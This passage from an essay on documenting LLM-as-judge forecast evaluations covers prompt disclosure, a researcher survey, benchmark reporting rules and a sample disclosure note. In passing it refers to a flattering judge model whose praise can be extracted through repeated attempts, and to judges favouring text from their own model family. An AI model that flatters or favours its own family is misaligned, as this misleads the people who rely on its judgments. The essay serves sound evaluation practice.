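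| Discarded replies and abandoned prompts | An author who keeps trying will eventually get praise |

*LLJ Cards* includes no question about whether the judge was told who made the forecast. The full prompt usually shows this, but not if the chatbot has stored from earlier conversations that the forecast is Ann's. Evaluators should also report whether a model drafted the rationale, since the judge may score text from its own model family higher.

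Researchers disagree about how much of this is necessary. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 89 researchers, of whom 82% said the exact version mattered and 69% considered the full prompt essential. But 89% described information about prompt tuning as desirable or exceptional rather than essential, and seven people recommended against including it. Leaving it out could be a serious problem in forecast evaluation, because three attempts were enough to make the flatterer's praise almost uninformative.

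Some research papers already disclose more. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) requires any evaluation with an LLM judge to report how much repeated judgments vary and how often the model gives an unusable answer or abstains. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) has an appendix that lists every run and says whether the researchers had committed to it in advance. That would be excessive for a newsletter, but Ann could cover the essentials in a few lines:

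> On 5 October I gave Model A, version 2.1, the question, the criteria and my rationale, with memory off. The prompt below refers to the text as "a forecast" and doesn't name an author. I ran it ten times and got eight replies that 80% was too high and two that it was about right. I discarded none and tried no other prompt.
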